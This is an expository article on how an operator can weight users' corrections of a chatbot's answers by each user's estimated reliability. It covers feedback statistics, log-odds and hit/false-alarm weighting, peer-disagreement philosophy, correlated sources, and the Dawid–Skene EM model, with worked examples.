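# Weighting user corrections by estimated reliability

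## What a user correction is as evidence

Users sometimes tell an AI chatbot that it is wrong. Some of these corrections are right, many are not, and the company running the chatbot usually can't quickly tell which. Weighting corrections by estimated reliability partly solves this problem. The company estimates how often each user's corrections hold up and gives more weight to those from more accurate users. The statistical methods are decades older than chatbots. Researchers developed them to work out the right answer when many fallible people judged the same items, such as patients' records, and disagreed.

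*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that cites an official notice for a Friday application deadline and a user who replies that the notice lists Monday. Suppose three hundred people asked the assistant the same question in one week and got the same answer. Four replied that the deadline is Monday, one replied that it is Thursday, one wrote only "that's wrong", and the other 294 wrote nothing about it. The operator, the company that runs the assistant, has to decide whether the answer is wrong. The four who said Monday may all have read last year's notice, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks, or they may be the only people who opened this year's.

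### The table of users and claims

A correction (or pushback) is a user's statement that an AI system's answer is wrong, with or without a replacement answer. The claim is the single statement in dispute, here the deadline. Labellers are people who judge items in a labelling project, and the statistical models treat a correcting user as a labeller. An answer key is a set of claims whose right answers the operator knows from an independent check, such as a staff member reading the notice. Reliability is how often a person's judgments are correct, and it can vary with the kind of claim, since someone who knows visa rules well may know little about tax rules.

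The methods all start from a table with a row for each user and a column for each claim:

| | Deadline (assistant: Friday) | Fee (assistant: £40) | Age limit (assistant: 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | Monday | | |
| User B | Monday | £45 | |
| User C | Thursday | | 35 |
| User D | "wrong" | | |
| User E | | | |

Without an answer key, the operator has to infer both the true answer for each column and the reliability of each row from the filled cells. Even in this toy table, if staff check the fee and find that it is £45, User B's answer about the deadline becomes a little more credible.

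### How corrections differ from paid labels

In a paid labelling project, the operator assigns the work. Five labellers might each judge the same two hundred photographs, choosing from a fixed list of answers, and their pay doesn't depend on whether they agree. A table of each labeller's answer for each photograph is nearly full, whereas a table of user corrections is nearly empty and its entries are not missing at random.

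Most users leave little data from which to estimate their reliability. After cleaning WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in exchange for free access to GPT models, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 scrambled internet addresses. That is about 1.4 conversations per address, and an address does not reliably identify one person. A commercial operator with logins sees longer histories, though not necessarily many more corrections. In the programming assistant Cider Chat, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), the average user wrote about 97 messages, but users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6 percent of turns, or less than one rating per person on average. If a user has sent only one correction and it was right, that perfect record is almost no evidence that the user is reliable.

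Users who agree mostly keep quiet, and so do many who were badly served. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to review 100,000 WildChat conversations. It marked 62,557 as failures, and in 79 percent of those the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. Only 12 percent were plainly visible. These numbers should be discounted somewhat, because a "failure" here can be an answer that missed the user's goal without stating anything false, and 63 percent of the conversations contain a single user message, so the user had no later message in which to object. Even in longer conversations, 50 percent of failures were silent. When Potts and Sudhof reran 2,000 of the single-message prompts on newer models, failures fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent and stayed mostly silent, although silence is almost guaranteed when the user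 sends only one message.

Some silent users have checked the answer somewhere else. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), a study of 9,830 conversations with its Claude models, found that people questioned Claude's reasoning somewhat less often when Claude had produced a document or a program. One possible reason it gives is that they were running the code or showing the draft to a colleague, where Anthropic could not see it. So in the deadline case, the operator cannot count the 294 silent users as votes for Friday, but it cannot disregard them either.

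It can also be hard to work out what users are objecting to. A paid labeller ticks a box, but a user types "no, it's after the weekend", and a person or program has to recognise this as a vote for Monday on the same claim that another user disputed in different words. Software has had difficulty even with the earlier step of spotting the objection. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, had a language model pick out feedback in chats that they had already marked up by hand. Of the 134 cases it picked out, 58 were genuine, and it missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Classifiers have improved since. When Biswas and Lin's model labelled a message as disputing an answer, a human reviewer agreed 92 percent of the time, but Biswas and Lin did not measure how many disputes the model missed.

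Last, the operator may not know who saw an answer and did not correct it. A paid labelling project records which labeller saw which item. A chatbot words the same claim differently for each person and may place it deep in a long reply, so its logs show little more than that the text reached the screen. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to detect unread answers by flagging users who sent their next message within 30 seconds and too soon for the length of the reply. This catches some users who skim, but it cannot separate a user who read a deadline in the reply and accepted it from one who only looked for the address.

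### How often users object, and how often they are right

Published rates of user feedback range from a fraction of a percent to nearly every message, mostly because researchers counted different things. Hong and colleagues found 65 presses of the dislike button and 199 written complaints in 40,000 sessions of a large Chinese assistant. Biswas and Lin studied 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, and found that the user asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 percent of them. They excluded users who left without replying, and they counted replies such as "are you sure?" toward the 28.7 percent.

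"Feedback" also covers much more than corrections. Don-Yehiya and her co-authors marked 101 cases of it by hand in 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. In 37 cases the user just rephrased the request, in 24 the user asked for clarification, and 9 were praise. In the other 31, the user told the model it was wrong, and only 18 of those included information on how to fix the error.

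Objections also cluster within conversations. Biswas and Lin found that in a tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70 percent of the answers. Users who had just disputed an answer disputed the next one 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 10.1 percent for users who had just accepted one. An operator who counts messages instead of people will therefore count a persistent user several times.

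None of this establishes whether the objectors are right. To judge that, the operator needs the hit rate, the probability that a user corrects a wrong answer, and the false-alarm rate, the probability that a user corrects a right one. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) comes close to measuring them. The study takes 1,777 WildChat exchanges in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and uses a language model to judge whether the assistant was correct. After a challenge, users pushed back 24 percent of the time when the assistant was wrong and 19 percent when it was right. After an endorsement, they pushed back 12 percent of the time when it was wrong and 7 percent when it was right.

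Taken at face value, pushback after a challenge is only about 1.2 times as likely when the assistant is wrong as when it is right, which should barely change the operator's opinion. The true ratio may be higher. When a different model judged correctness on a smaller sample of challenges, the pushback rates were 27 percent when the assistant was wrong and 14 percent when it was right, a ratio of nearly two. Mistakes in the correctness labels would also tend to bring the two rates closer together. In addition, the challenges concerned users' own opinions, which people may defend differently from something like a deadline. A few operators, including the language-learning company Duolingo, have directly measured the share of user reports that are correct. Simulated users are not a good substitute for such measurements. Huang's main simulator, built on a GPT model, disputed 49 percent of wrong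 challenges and 21 percent of right ones, so it distinguished them far better than the people it stood in for.

### Whether corrections help to fix the answer

Two studies of conversation logs asked whether the content of user feedback is any use to a model, and reached opposite conclusions.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated by hand every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS. Feedback, mostly negative, made up more than half of the messages later in a conversation. They then collected 1,000 exchanges from each source in which the user was dissatisfied, and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers, once from the original question alone and once with the failed answer and the user's complaint as well. A reward model, trained to score answers roughly as human raters would, compared the results.

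On the LMSYS data, the answer written with the complaint scored higher than the answer written from scratch only 48 percent of the time when the reward model could see the complaint, and 19 percent when it could not. With WildChat data, training the small model Mistral-7B on rewrites that used the complaints, rather than on from-scratch rewrites, raised its score from 5.77 to 6.32 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered it from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions. Liu and colleagues concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal to learn from.

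Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) disagree in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took 500 hard questions with good answers and had Gemini 3 Flash write four damaged versions of each answer, each with one planted error, such as a swapped name or a reversed condition. Gemini also wrote the correction a user might send. Gemini and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised the 2,000 damaged answers with and without the correction, and a stronger model judged whether the error was gone. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations.

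| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Even a bare statement that the answer was wrong helped, by about 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller.

The two studies disagree largely because they measured different things. Liu and colleagues measured which whole answer a scoring model preferred, while the 2026 team checked whether the revision had fixed the particular fault. When the 2026 team compared whole answers instead, they got much the same result as Liu and colleagues. On planted errors, the judging model preferred Gemini's revisions made without feedback by 37.8 to 27.2 percent, with the rest ties. On the real conversations, even when only the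 revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge picked it in just 34 percent of Gemini's cases and 54 percent of Qwen's. The team suggests that a judge tends to miss the same errors that a model of similar ability cannot repair unaided, and that it rewards polish instead.

For planted errors this is convincing, because human annotators agreed closely with the automatic check on whether an error was gone (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On the real conversations kappa was 0.24, so those rows of the table are weak evidence. The two teams also used different material. The 2026 team first removed feedback that would not apply to other people asking the same question, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. This left only 47.9 percent of the feedback.

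Neither team tested whether users are right. When researchers plant an error, the correction is true by design. In the real conversations, an answer counted as "fixed" if it did what the user asked, so a model could pass by adopting a false correction.

Still, if a judging model often fails to recognise a good correction, an operator cannot rely on a model alone to decide which corrections to believe, and it becomes useful to know who sent them. Hong and colleagues found something similar when they gave 26 general-purpose models answers that users had liked or disliked. The most accurate model overall, Claude Opus 4.7, identified 61.5 percent of the disliked answers, though many of those were long-winded or tactless and contained no factual error.

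### Counting every correction equally

The baseline is to count every correction equally, whoever sent it. For each claim, the operator adds up w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, where c is 1 if a user corrected the claim and 0 if not, and w is the user's weight, which equal counting sets to 1 for everyone. The operator acts once the total passes some threshold. The Friday deadline then has six corrections against it, and Monday is the most common replacement, with four. Liu and colleagues did much the same in training. They used negative feedback without regard to who had given it, and they list as a limitation that they treated feedback at every point in a conversation as equally important. The rule is simple, easy to explain to users, and hard to beat when everyone is about equally reliable or when the operator knows nothing about anyone.

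A weight above 1 can affect human review or training. In review, it can move a claim up the queue, and a badly chosen weight does little harm because a person checks the claim before anything happens to it. In training, a heavier correction changes the model's parameters more, and a mistake can reach everybody who asks later.

The weight can also make the assistant more willing to concede during the conversation, with no reviewer in between. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured how conceding affects accuracy when users push back without giving a reason, using multiple-choice questions and four small open models. Pushback did not improve the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-4B, when it had to reply within 96 tokens (word fragments). With 1,024 tokens, the model corrected 43 percent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. If a model starts with a share *a* of its answers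 right, then corrects a share *r* of its errors under pressure and abandons a share *k* of its correct answers, its accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*r* − *ak*. A model that starts out 80 percent right and corrects 43 percent of its errors becomes more accurate only if it abandons fewer than about 11 percent of its correct answers.

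## How much weight a known error rate justifies

Counting every correction equally gives a user who is nearly always right the same weight as one who is guessing. If the operator knew how reliable each user was, they could calculate exactly how much more weight the more reliable user should get. Operators usually have to estimate reliability, but this section starts with the case where it is known.

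### Log-odds weights

Suppose a deadline is either Friday or Monday, and an operator initially considers both equally likely. Each user votes for one day. A user is right with probability p, whichever day is correct, and users err independently of one another.

By Bayes' rule, the odds on Monday after a vote equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier that vote is if Monday is true than if Friday is. A user votes Monday with probability p if Monday is true and 1 − p if Friday is. Each Monday vote therefore multiplies the odds on Monday by p/(1 − p), and each Friday vote divides them by the same factor. Since the errors are independent, the operator can multiply the factors from all users together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

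log odds on Monday = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where w = log(p/(1 − p))

Here x is +1 for a Monday vote and −1 for a Friday vote, and the operator picks Monday if the sum is positive. Nitzan and Paroush proved in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) that no other way of combining the votes is right more often. Berend and Kontorovich give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). For any pattern of votes, the rule picks the answer that makes the pattern more probable, so departing from it can only replace a likelier answer with a less likely one.

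Suppose one user with p = 0.9 votes Monday and two users with p = 0.6 vote Friday. The Monday vote contributes a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the two Friday votes contribute 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The odds on Monday are 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, so Monday is correct with probability 0.8, although a simple majority would have picked Friday. Over many claims, a majority vote among these three users is right 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the weighted vote, which matches the best user's accuracy. The other two can never outvote that user, but their votes affect how confident the operator should be. That confidence should be 95 percent when all three agree and 80 percent when both of the others disagree with the best user.

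| p | p/(1 − p) | Weight (natural log) | Users with p = 0.6 needed to outvote this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 12 |

Raising a user's reliability from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the weight, because the user makes a tenth as many mistakes. The last column assumes that all the 0.6 users vote the same way, which they seldom do. It takes about forty of them for the majority to be right as often as one 0.9 user.

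A user with p = 0.5 gets zero weight, because their votes look the same whichever answer is true. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, which reverses the vote, as *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out. A labeller who has mixed up the two buttons and is wrong 90 percent of the time is as informative as one who is right 90 percent of the time, provided the operator knows about the mix-up. Majority voting counts every vote equally, so it can't correct for such labellers. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of the crowd must be competent for majority voting to work when the rest may always be wrong. If the competent labellers are right 60 percent of the time, they must make up more than 83 percent of the crowd.

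Reversing votes makes sense only when there are two options. With seven weekdays to choose from, a user who names the right one 40 percent of the time does far better than chance and deserves positive weight.

### Hit rates and false-alarm rates

A correction differs from a vote of this kind in two ways. First, the operator does have a prior leaning, because most of the assistant's answers are right. Second, a user who does not correct an answer has not voted for it. Someone who corrects only 30 percent of the wrong answers they see may just not bother with the rest, so that rate does not make them a judge with p = 0.3 whose opinions need reversing.

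Chair and Varshney solved the same problem in 1986 for sensors that either raise an alarm or stay quiet, and *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rule. The operator starts from the prior log odds that the answer is wrong. A correction from a user with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f adds log(h/f), and a silence adds log((1 − h)/(1 − f)), which is negative whenever h is larger than f. If h equals f, neither is evidence. The log-odds weight of the previous section is the special case in which h = p and f = 1 − p.

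Suppose 95 percent of the assistant's answers are right, and two users each correct 30 percent of the wrong answers they see. The first user also corrects 1 percent of the right answers, and the second corrects 5 percent. If each sees a thousand answers, 50 are wrong, and each user corrects 15 of those. The first user also corrects 9.5 right answers on average, so the chance that one of their corrections is valid is 15/24.5, or about 0.61. The second user corrects 47.5 right answers on average, so the chance is 15/62.5, or 0.24.

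So a four-percentage-point difference in the false-alarm rate determines whether a correction is more likely right than wrong. Doubling the second user's hit rate to 0.6 would help less, raising the chance that the correction is right to only 0.39. The ratio of about 1.2 in Huang's data would raise the operator's estimate only from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

The share of a user's corrections that turn out to be right can't be used as p, because it depends on how often the assistant is wrong. The second user's corrections are wrong about three times in four. If an operator put 0.24 into the log-odds formula as that user's p, the weight would be negative, and the operator would trust an answer more after this user disputed it. In fact, the user's correction raises the probability that the answer is wrong to nearly five times what it was before.

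For the same reason, corrections deserve less belief as assistants improve. If the assistant were right 99 percent of the time, a correction from the careful user would be valid with probability 0.23 instead of 0.61, even though the user was just as reliable. An operator who measured how often corrections were valid on an old model and applied that figure to a better one would make the new model concede too often.

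A user's silence is weak evidence that an answer is correct. If the careful user reads an answer without correcting it, the probability of error falls from 5 percent to 3.6 percent, so it takes about ten such silences to cancel one correction. Most users have hit rates far below 0.3, and their silence is even weaker evidence. If 1 percent of the people who ask about the deadline would correct a wrong date and 0.1 percent would correct a right one, one silence lowers the odds of error by less than 1 percent. The 294 silent users in the deadline case together divide the odds by about 14, which cancels slightly more than one of the six corrections. The effect is smaller if many of them never read the date and the 1 percent doesn't already account for that.

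### The equal weight view

Philosophers have asked a similar question about how far you should change your view when someone whose judgment is as good as yours disagrees with you. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, on which you should give that person's conclusion the same weight as your own. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn who won. If one of them were entitled to be 70 percent sure she was right each time they disagreed, she could become almost certain that she was the better judge by counting the disagreements, without checking any results. Elga thinks this is absurd, and he seems to be right.

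An operator could make the same mistake by marking a correction as false whenever the assistant, asked again, gives the same answer. Users who often disagree with the assistant would then seem unreliable, and the assistant would seem increasingly reliable, even though nobody had checked the notice.

The equal weight view's name is a little misleading, because the view calls for equal weight only between people whom you judge equally likely to be right if they disagree. It therefore implies that more reliable users should get more weight. In its general form, your confidence that you are right should match the confidence you would have had before thinking the question through, given the circumstances of the disagreement. If you rated the other person as the better judge, you should conclude that they are probably right. With known reliabilities and independent errors, this is the log-odds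 rule. When a user with p = 0.9 and a user with p = 0.6 disagree about a two-way question, the odds are 9 to 1.5 and the first is right with probability 6/7. When both have p = 0.9, the probability is one half.

The circumstances of a disagreement matter as much as the people in it. Elga discusses two friends who split a modest restaurant bill and get $28 and $280. The one who got $28 can stay confident, because she would have said beforehand that when her friend's answer seems crazy to her, the friend has usually made a mistake. For an operator, the relevant rates therefore depend on the kind of correction as well as the user. The same person may be right far more often when quoting a notice than when typing "that's wrong".

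Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view lets opinions override the evidence they came from. For example, two people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 0.2. One arrives at 0.2, and the other misreads the evidence and arrives at 0.8. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who got it right has to move as far as the person who got it wrong, and that what the evidence supported stops mattering once they have shared their estimates.

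Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, replies that the view concerns how to respond to one piece of evidence, the other person's disagreement, and doesn't guarantee that the resulting belief is rational. The person who started at 0.8 still has the original evidence they misread, so they should have moved further. The person who started at 0.2 reasoned well and then received misleading news, and they were not at fault for taking it into account.

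The reply seems right to that extent, but Kelly's point is still useful here. He accepts weighting peers equally when their opinions are the only evidence, as they are for an operator who has only a column of corrections. An operator who can open the notice has better evidence than a vote count and should use it, by including it in the prior when applying Bayes' rule. If a staff member has just checked the Friday date and the chance of an error is down to one in a thousand, a correction from the careful user raises that chance only to about 3 percent.

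### When users share a source

This arithmetic multiplies factors from different users, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the true answer. Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption behind the log-odds rule, since an operator can estimate the prior from data. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that independence is also why each user's weight depends only on that user's reliability.

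The deadline case shows how much the result depends on whether the corrections are independent. With rates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent, each of the six corrections multiplies the odds of error by ten. Together with the 294 silences, they turn a 5 percent chance of error into odds of about 3,700 to 1 that Friday is wrong. But if the four users who said Monday all read the same web page, their corrections count as only one, and the odds fall to 3.7 to 1, a probability of 0.79. If the operator then finds that the page was last year's notice, those four corrections no longer count, and the probability falls to 0.27.

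Better weights do not fix this. If those four users had excellent records, the log-odds rule would give each of them a large weight and so count the same mistake four times, more heavily than equal counting would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this effect with nine language models. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other on 1,000 items, and Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. Kohli then used n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, to calculate how many independent voters the models were equivalent to. With r at 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters.

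The panel was right 72 percent of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, but if they had been independent, their agreement would have made a correct answer practically certain. Across four datasets, weighting the judges by accuracy and other established methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers. Adding voters also helps little. By the same formula, a thousand voters whose errors correlate at just 0.1 are about as informative as ten independent voters (*Odds Law*, 2026).

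Human users probably share the same mistakes less often than language models do, but many now check one chatbot against another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Users who paste in another chatbot's answer as a correction will pass on these shared errors, and will appear to have reached the same conclusion independently.

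*Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) derives an exact rule for dependent reports, but the rule needs the correlations among every pair, trio and larger group of reporters. For ten users that makes 1,013 numbers for each possible state of the claim, which no operator could estimate from a nearly empty table. Counting sources instead of people is more practical. The operator can ask users where they saw the other date, and merge corrections that cite the same page or repeat the same wording. A shared source may still be correct. The four Monday users may have read this year's notice, and since they all point to one document, a single check settles all four corrections.

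## Estimating reliability without an answer key: the Dawid–Skene model

The log-odds rule assumes that each user's reliability is known. An operator with an answer key can estimate it as the share of the user's judgments that match the key. Without a key, the operator needs the right answers to estimate how reliable each user is, but needs to know which users are reliable to work out the right answers.

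Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate everyone's error rates together, without treating any one person's answers as the truth. If a hospital instead treated the senior doctor's diagnoses as the truth and marked the junior doctors against them, every disagreement would count as a junior's mistake, even when the senior was wrong, so the juniors would look worse than they are.

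### Five anaesthetists and 45 patients

Dawid and Skene were working on patient records. Doctors who question the same patient sometimes record different answers, and nobody has the "true" answer to compare them with. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, reanalysed the data from the 1979 paper. Five anaesthetists read a standard form about each of 45 patients and graded the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. The first anaesthetist read all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the others read them once, so each patient has seven grades.

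The method starts from a guess at the right grades. It uses the guess to estimate each anaesthetist's error rates, uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until neither changes. This is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. Dawid and Skene described their experience with it as preliminary and called it a "slow but sure" way of getting the estimates. No round makes the fit to the data worse, but the algorithm can settle on a poor answer.

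In the reanalysis, about 37 percent of the patients were grade 1, 41 percent grade 2, 14 percent grade 3 and 7 percent grade 4. The first anaesthetist graded true grade 1 patients correctly 86 percent of the time, and most of the anaesthetists' errors were off by one grade. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model gave one grade a probability close to 1. The third patient, who received three 1s and four 2s, was one of the exceptions, with a 0.61 probability of being grade 2. These estimates treat the first anaesthetist's three readings as if three people had made them independently. That assumption is optimistic, since someone who misreads a form once may well misread it the same way a few weeks later.

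### The model

Each claim i belongs to one true class. For corrections, the classes could be "the answer is wrong" and "the answer is right", or there could be one for each possible deadline. The model has two sets of unknowns. The class frequency πₖ is the share of claims in class k. The confusion matrix of labeller j contains the probabilities θⱼ(l | k) that j reports l when the truth is k. With two classes, a user's confusion matrix consists of the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and their complements.

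Like the log-odds rule, the model assumes that labellers err independently once the true class is fixed, which is called conditional independence. If yᵢⱼ is the answer of labeller j on claim i, the probability of all the observed answers, called the likelihood, is then

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)

The inner product runs over the labellers who judged claim i, and the sum covers every class the claim might belong to. The EM algorithm looks for the frequencies and confusion matrices that make L as large as possible, and each round has two steps. The E-step computes the probability qᵢ(k) that claim i belongs to class k, given the current estimates:

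qᵢ(k) = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k) / Σₘ πₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | m)

The M-step then re-estimates the frequencies and confusion matrices by counting, with each claim split between the classes in proportion to those probabilities:

θⱼ(l | k) = Σᵢ qᵢ(k) [yᵢⱼ = l] / Σᵢ qᵢ(k)

πₖ = average of qᵢ(k) over all claims

The bracket equals 1 if labeller j gave answer l and 0 otherwise, and the sums for θⱼ cover only the claims that j judged.

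*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through an E-step with two classes, which could be wrong and right answers. Suppose 20 percent of answers are wrong. The first user has a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40, the second 0.65 and 0.30, and the third 0.90 and 0.20. The first two say an answer is wrong and the third says it is right. The product for "wrong" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and for "right" it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. So the answer is wrong with probability 0.11, although two of the three users objected.

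A full confusion matrix can describe people whom a single accuracy figure would misjudge, such as users who object too readily.

The Dawid–Skene model has many parameters to estimate. With five anaesthetists and four possible grades, there are 63, estimated from 315 recorded grades. If the classes were the seven weekdays, each user would need 42. A common simplification, the one-coin model, gives each labeller a single accuracy p and spreads the errors evenly over the wrong answers. With two equally likely classes, its E-step is the log-odds rule.

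### One round by hand

Three users judge five claims. A 1 means the user thinks the assistant's answer is wrong, and a 0 means the user thinks it is right.

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Claim 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| User B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of 1 after the first E-step | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

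The majority row is the first guess at the truth. A matches it five times out of five, B four times and C three times. Adding one to each user's count of right answers and one to the count of wrong answers gives estimated accuracies of 6/7, 5/7 and 4/7. The extra counts keep any estimate from being exactly 0 or 1.

In the E-step, each user's vote multiplies or divides the odds that the answer is wrong by p/(1 − p), which is 6 for A, 2.5 for B and 4/3 for C. On claim 5, A and C say the answer is wrong and B says it is right, so the odds are 6 × 4/3 ÷ 2.5 = 3.2, or a probability of 0.76. This assumes the answer was equally likely to be right or wrong before the votes. If 95 percent of the assistant's answers were right, the same votes would give a probability of 0.14.

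The M-step counts each user's right answers again, this time in fractions. User A voted for the likelier answer on every claim, so A gets 0.92 + 0.95 + 0.92 + 0.95 + 0.76 = 4.50 right answers out of five. With the extra counts, A's accuracy is 5.50/7, or 0.79. B's is 0.71 and C's is 0.55.

All three accuracies have fallen, because the first guess treated the majority as certain and the second does not. In the next E-step the probability that claim 5's answer is wrong drops to 0.64, and then to 0.58. If the rounds continue, it settles at exactly 0.5, with A and B at about 0.69 and C at 0.5, whereas a majority vote would have marked the answer wrong, two to one. On the four claims where A and B agree, C agrees with them twice and disagrees twice, as someone tossing a coin would on average. C's vote therefore has no weight, and the equally weighted votes of A and B cancel out on claim 5.

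### Reliability as agreement

Nobody checked any of the five claims, so the accuracies came entirely from who agreed with whom. For the one-coin model with two classes, a short formula shows this directly. Two users agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if g is the share of claims on which A and B agree,

2g − 1 = (2p_A − 1)(2p_B − 1)

Three users make three pairs and give three such equations, which can be solved for each accuracy:

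(2p_A − 1)² = (2g_AB − 1)(2g_AC − 1) / (2g_BC − 1)

If A and B agree on 74 percent of claims, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent, the estimated accuracies are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. *Spectral Methods Meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses a general version of this formula to get starting values for the EM algorithm.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derive the equivalent for three medical tests, each with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. (Latent class analysis is statisticians' name for the family of models that includes Dawid and Skene's.) A test gets a high estimated hit rate and a low estimated false-alarm rate if it agrees strongly with the other two, relative to how strongly they agree with each other. This makes sense under conditional independence, because two tests can then agree more than chance only if both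 detect the disease.

Without an answer key, a user's estimated reliability depends on how well they agree with other users, and agreement counts for more when those users also agree with others. This estimate reflects accuracy only if the truth is the main reason users agree. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes/no question agree perfectly.

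Workers can also be right and still disagree with most of the others. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) describes a crowd in which half the workers are right 80 percent of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. With 10,000 items, 100 of them rare, the specialists in rare items are right on 50.3 percent of items overall and get almost no weight, so people who are guessing decide the rare items. A majority vote does better in this case because it counts the specialists as much as everyone else. The same thing can happen to a group whose valid corrections concern subjects that most users know little about.

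### When the data determine the answer

With only two users, the data cannot determine how reliable each is. If they agree on 74 percent of claims, their accuracies could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 1 and 0.74, or about 0.85 each. Adding a third user determines the accuracies in the one-coin model, which gives each user a single accuracy. If each user instead has a separate hit rate and false-alarm rate, three users have six unknown rates, and the class frequency is a seventh unknown. Three yes/no answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies sum to one, so the data also supply seven numbers. Pepe and Janes note that the model uses all seven, leaving none to check whether the errors are independent.

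Medical researchers use the same rule. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study in a Nairobi settlement, needed at least three tests because it had one population of patients. Two tests would have been enough for two populations with different infection rates, as long as each test was equally accurate in both. Similarly, an operator with only two users could in principle compare them across two subjects in which the assistant makes mistakes at different rates.

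Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, derive a general result from Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables. If there are enough labellers to form three groups that are independent given the true class, and each group can tell the classes apart, the data almost always determine the parameters. "Almost always" means that the exceptions have zero volume among all possible parameter values.

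Counting unknowns is not a safe substitute for this result. Allman and colleagues cite a case with three classes and four yes/no variables, where infinitely many parameter values fit equally well even though the data supply 15 numbers for 14 unknowns. An operator would have this problem if they sorted claims into right, wrong and ambiguous using four users who could only accept or reject each claim.

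### Mirror images and bad starting points

Even when the data determine the parameters, they do so only up to a renaming of the classes. In the one-coin formula, the square root can be positive or negative, so accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for A, B and C give the same agreement rates as accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with every true answer reversed. With seven classes, there are 5,040 ways to assign the class names.

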